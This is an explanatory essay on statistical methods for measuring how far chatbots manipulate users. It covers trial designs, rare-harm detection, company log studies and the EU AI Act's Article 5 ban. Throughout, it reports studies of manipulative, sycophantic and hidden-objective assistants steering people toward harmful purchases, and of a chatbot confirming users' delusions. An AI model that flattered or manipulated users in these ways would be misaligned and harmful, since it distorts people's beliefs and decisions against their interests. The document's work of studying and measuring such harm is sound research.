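A company could find the most affected users more easily if a program could estimate from a conversation how far the user's belief had moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness, including one developed on courtroom transcripts and one on film dialogue. Their scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift, except for a rating of the conversation's overall persuasiveness. That rating's correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that a model's propensity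 to manipulate is a poor guide to how effectively it does so.

The researchers then gave four older language models the transcript, the statement and the user's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the user's profile raised one model's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and made almost no difference to the other three.

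These correlations are well above chance but too low to identify individuals. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 20 points. Guessing that everyone would move by the average of 3.3 points would have given a typical error of about 22.

Noise also limits how well any program can predict the changes. If the control group's standard deviation were 20 points, persuasion would account for only $84/484$, or 17%, of the variance. A program that measured persuasion perfectly but used no other information would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.17}$, or about 0.42, with the observed changes. The models could do better because they also had the first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can't go up much, so a model could predict some of the changes from the first rating alone.

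### The share of users a chatbot turns

A randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each group. It can't show what any one person would have done in the other group, so it doesn't directly give the share of people the treatment harmed.

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 28% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option with the neutral assistant and 61% with the manipulative one. For simplicity, suppose these percentages describe 100 similar users who each made one decision. Let $b$ be the number who would shift to a harmful option whichever assistant they used.

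| | Bad choice with manipulative assistant | Good choice with manipulative assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choice with neutral assistant | $b$ | $28 - b$ | 28 |
| Good choice with neutral assistant | $61 - b$ | $11 + b$ | 72 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

If $b$ users would choose badly with either assistant, the manipulative assistant changed $61 - b$ users' choices from good to bad. The trial's totals don't determine $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 28, so the assistant made between 33 and 61 users' choices worse. At 33, it improved nobody's choice, while at 61 it also improved the choices of all 28 users who would have chosen badly with the neutral assistant.

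The upper limit is implausible, though a pushy assistant might make a few people suspicious enough to think harder and choose well. If no one reacts this way, the answer is exactly 33.

The same table gives a lower limit on the chance that the assistant was responsible for a particular bad choice. Of the 61 users who chose badly with the manipulative assistant, at least 33 would have chosen well with the neutral one, so the chance is at least 54%. But the experiment divided 233 people among six groups, and each person made three decisions, so the true difference between the assistants could easily be 12 points larger or smaller than 33. A smaller difference could bring the lower limit well below half.

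Information about users from before the conversation can narrow the range. Suppose half the users are inexperienced shoppers, of whom 50% choose badly with the neutral assistant and 90% with the manipulative one. For the experienced half, the figures are 6% and 32%, so the overall figures are still 28% and 61%. At least 40% of the inexperienced users would choose badly with either assistant, because 50% and 90% add up to 140%. The manipulative assistant therefore led 40% to 50% of inexperienced users and 26% to 32% of experienced ones to choose badly when they would have chosen well with the neutral one. That is 33% to 41% of all users, compared with 33% to 61% without the information about experience.

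Researchers could also have each person make several decisions with each assistant, in random order. Someone who repeatedly chose badly with the manipulative assistant but not with the other would probably be susceptible to its manipulation. But people might learn from one conversation and behave differently in the next.

### Extremes and subgroups

A quantile effect compares the same position in two groups, such as the median or the person who moved further than 95% of the others:

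$$\text{QE}(q) = Q_{\text{treated}}(q) - Q_{\text{control}}(q),$$

where $Q(q)$ is the shift that a share $q$ of the group falls below. Suppose the belief shifts of five people in a control group are −20, −5, 0, 5 and 20, and those of five people who talked to a chatbot are −20, −5, 0, 5 and 60. The averages differ by 8 points and the medians by nothing, but the largest shifts differ by 40. The difference between the averages gives no sign that the whole effect is at the top.

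A quantile effect describes a change in a group's distribution, and individuals may change rank within it. In this example, the chatbot might have moved one person from 20 to 60 and left everyone else alone. Or it might have moved one person from −20 to 60 and the other four down by 5 to 15 points each. Both cases would produce the same distributions in the two groups. Estimates for the tail also depend on few people, since the top 5% of a group of 500 is only 25.

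The next step is to look for traits that the people in the tail share. A statistical test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a difference where none exists. If researchers test 20 traits that make no difference and are unrelated to each other, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Sabour and colleagues tested at least 48 associations between people's characteristics and their decisions, across purchases and personal problems. They highlighted two significant associations, one with self-esteem and one with feeling bound by social norms. Chance alone would produce about 2.4 significant results in 48 tests. A strict correction would require a P value of about 0.001, and the smaller of the two P values was 0.008. The associations may be real, but they need confirmation in a new sample before anyone designs protection for people with low self-esteem.

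Even a real association between a trait and bad choices may not mean that people with the trait are easier to manipulate, because they may choose badly whichever assistant they have. To show that a trait makes people susceptible, researchers have to find a larger difference in choices between the neutral and manipulative assistants among people with that trait than among people without it. With two subgroups of equal size, detecting a difference between their effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

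### Harm too rare for a trial to see

If a harmful event happens to a share $p$ of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ users is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Among a billion users, an event that affects one in a thousand would happen to a million people. A trial would need about 3,000 chatbot users to be likely to see even one case. An experiment the size of *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which had 1,035 participants, would have about a one in three chance of seeing none. Even if none of those participants had been seriously harmed, the true rate could plausibly be as high as $3/1035$, or 0.3%.

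A single case doesn't show that the chatbot caused the event. Suppose the event happens to one person in a thousand without the chatbot and two in a thousand with it. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Safety rules make the problem worse by excluding some of the people and situations in which rare harm is most likely. For example, *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided extreme topics, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with illnesses.

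### What conversation logs show

Companies that run chatbots have enough conversations to find very rare events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 people for the first group and 1.2 million for each of the others.

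Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that a chatbot was distorting users' beliefs or decisions. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, there was severe potential for the user to form false beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. This was usually because Claude endorsed what the user already thought, and less often because it made something up.

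They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and immediately regretted sending it.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. This is another reason to study personal relationships more closely, although the figures measure potential rather than actual harm.

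Users' ratings did not reliably reveal the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only when users had acted against their values, and often said so. A company that looked for harmed users among its dissatisfied ones would miss many satisfied users who had adopted false beliefs.

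Logs can't prove that the chatbot caused a user's distress. Some of ChatGPT's users would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist, and distress may lead people to use a chatbot. OpenAI's figures include users who show signs of distress, whatever the cause.

The logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. A user who loses money or a friend by following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Classification errors could instead make the figures too high. If a classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

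Trends are also hard to interpret. In conversations that users chose to rate, signs of potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual, and it may reflect a change in who rated conversations or users' greater willingness to discuss personal problems.

A company could solve much of this measurement problem by combining its logs with random assignment. If it gave a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and kept the old one for the rest, a difference in the rate of distress between the groups would show an effect of the new version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find 23,500 people for each group. It would still need a way to learn what happened to people who stopped using the chatbot.

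### Effects that build up over time

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an open model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

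After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A study of only one conversation would have overstated the appeal of the warm versions. Yet people with a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in having an AI companion in future. Letting the chatbot see a user's earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although users clearly noticed that it remembered them.

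Over the month of the study, 23% of people became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. But about a quarter of people would have shown that combination if both ratings had drifted up or down at random.

Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. People who had a warm version had one extra case for every 23 people, compared with those who had a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Most of the 23% would therefore probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot. People who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version. These are net figures, so they don't show how many people the warm versions affected in each direction.

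The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

A three-week trial bears more directly on the worry about training for approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as willing to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. However, they spent no less time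 with others and were no more certain of their views.

A 0.19-point drop in satisfaction is small, but even a small change can increase the number of people at the extreme if it affects everyone equally. The figures that Ibrahim and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.95. If scores followed a bell curve, the share of people who are clearly dissatisfied (scoring below 4, the middle of the scale) would rise by about half, from 3.7% to 5.6%. This is a rough estimate, because satisfaction scores seldom follow a bell curve.

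A long trial can produce both strong and weak evidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot voice and conversation, and found no clear effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

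The longer a study lasts, the more people leave it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. When contacted again about a year later, only 439 replied, and 108 of them no longer used chatbots. Suppose 22 of the 439 (5%) had come to serious harm. The true share among all 1,182 could then be anywhere from 1.9%, if none of the 743 missing people had been seriously harmed, to 65%, if all of them had. The researchers used a statistical correction for people who left, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why they left. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of the daily users finished, so if 5% of those who finished had come to serious harm, the range would be about 4% to 15%.

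### A practical design

A trial to measure the spread properly could have four groups. One would do a daily task without a chatbot, and the others would talk to an honest assistant, a flattering one or one with a hidden objective. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made a similar comparison over three weeks, with a group that did a task without AI, and checked daily that people were taking part. To test whether inferring users' thoughts makes the harm worse, researchers could give half of the assistants in each chatbot group a profile of the user.

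Everyone would rate the relevant statements twice before the first conversation, a few days apart. The difference between the two ratings would measure the noise in the ratings, and their average would give a more reliable starting point. After several conversations over a month, people would make a decision with a small amount of real money at stake. They would then report any influence they had noticed and recall their original opinion.

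Before starting, the researchers would define a harmful outcome, such as moving at least 30 points towards a choice that is bad for the user. Suppose this happens to 10% of people with the honest assistant and 15% with the one that has a hidden objective. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs about 680 people in each group, or about 3,400 in total if a fifth of participants drop out.

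For each group, researchers should report the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the share of harmful outcomes, as well as the average. They should name two or three subgroups in advance. They could look for others in half of the data and test what they find on the other half. They should also try hard to reach everyone who leaves the study, even if only to ask one question about how they are.

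This trial would be large enough to study common harm but far too small for harm that affects one user in a thousand. To study harm that rare, the researchers would need a company's help to compare versions of a chatbot across many more users, consent to check on people outside the chat, and clinicians who could step in when someone was in danger.

### Evidence for the Article 5 test

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made,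 in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on it two days later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. A company therefore couldn't defend a flattering chatbot just by showing that the flattery arose by accident during training, though it might argue over the word "purposefully".

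A chatbot doesn't break the rule just by being engaging. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that the guidelines consider unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to be more engaging, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. Personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative either. The warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues probably wouldn't break the rule through warmth alone.

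| What the test requires | Evidence that could show it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot's instructions, training records and many transcripts; what users say they noticed | One conversation seldom reveals an omission |
| Distorted behaviour | A randomised trial that compares real decisions | Most trials measure beliefs or hypothetical choices |
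| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Lower limits on the share of users the chatbot turned | A trial can't identify which users those were |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Financial or medical records, complaints and logs from randomised releases | Researchers can't ethically cause the harm in a trial |

Significant harm is the hardest part to show. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small losses to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. The Act also counts significant harm to a group of people, so many small losses might qualify, but a regulator or court would have to decide how to add them up.

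The words "reasonably likely" allow a regulator to combine different kinds of evidence. A trial with small stakes could show that a chatbot steers a third of savers towards a fund with higher fees. The fund's published fees would then show what that choice costs. In the earlier example, losing half a percentage point of growth a year cost a saver with £10,000 about £5,700 over 30 years. A regulator could establish this without waiting 30 years, and would then have to decide whether the loss was significant.

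This approach works less well for rare harm. Delaying cancer treatment would count as significant harm by any definition, but a trial with small stakes can't show how often a chatbot would persuade someone to do it. A regulator would need the company's logs, medical records from users who agreed to share them, and a comparison group that used a different version of the chatbot.
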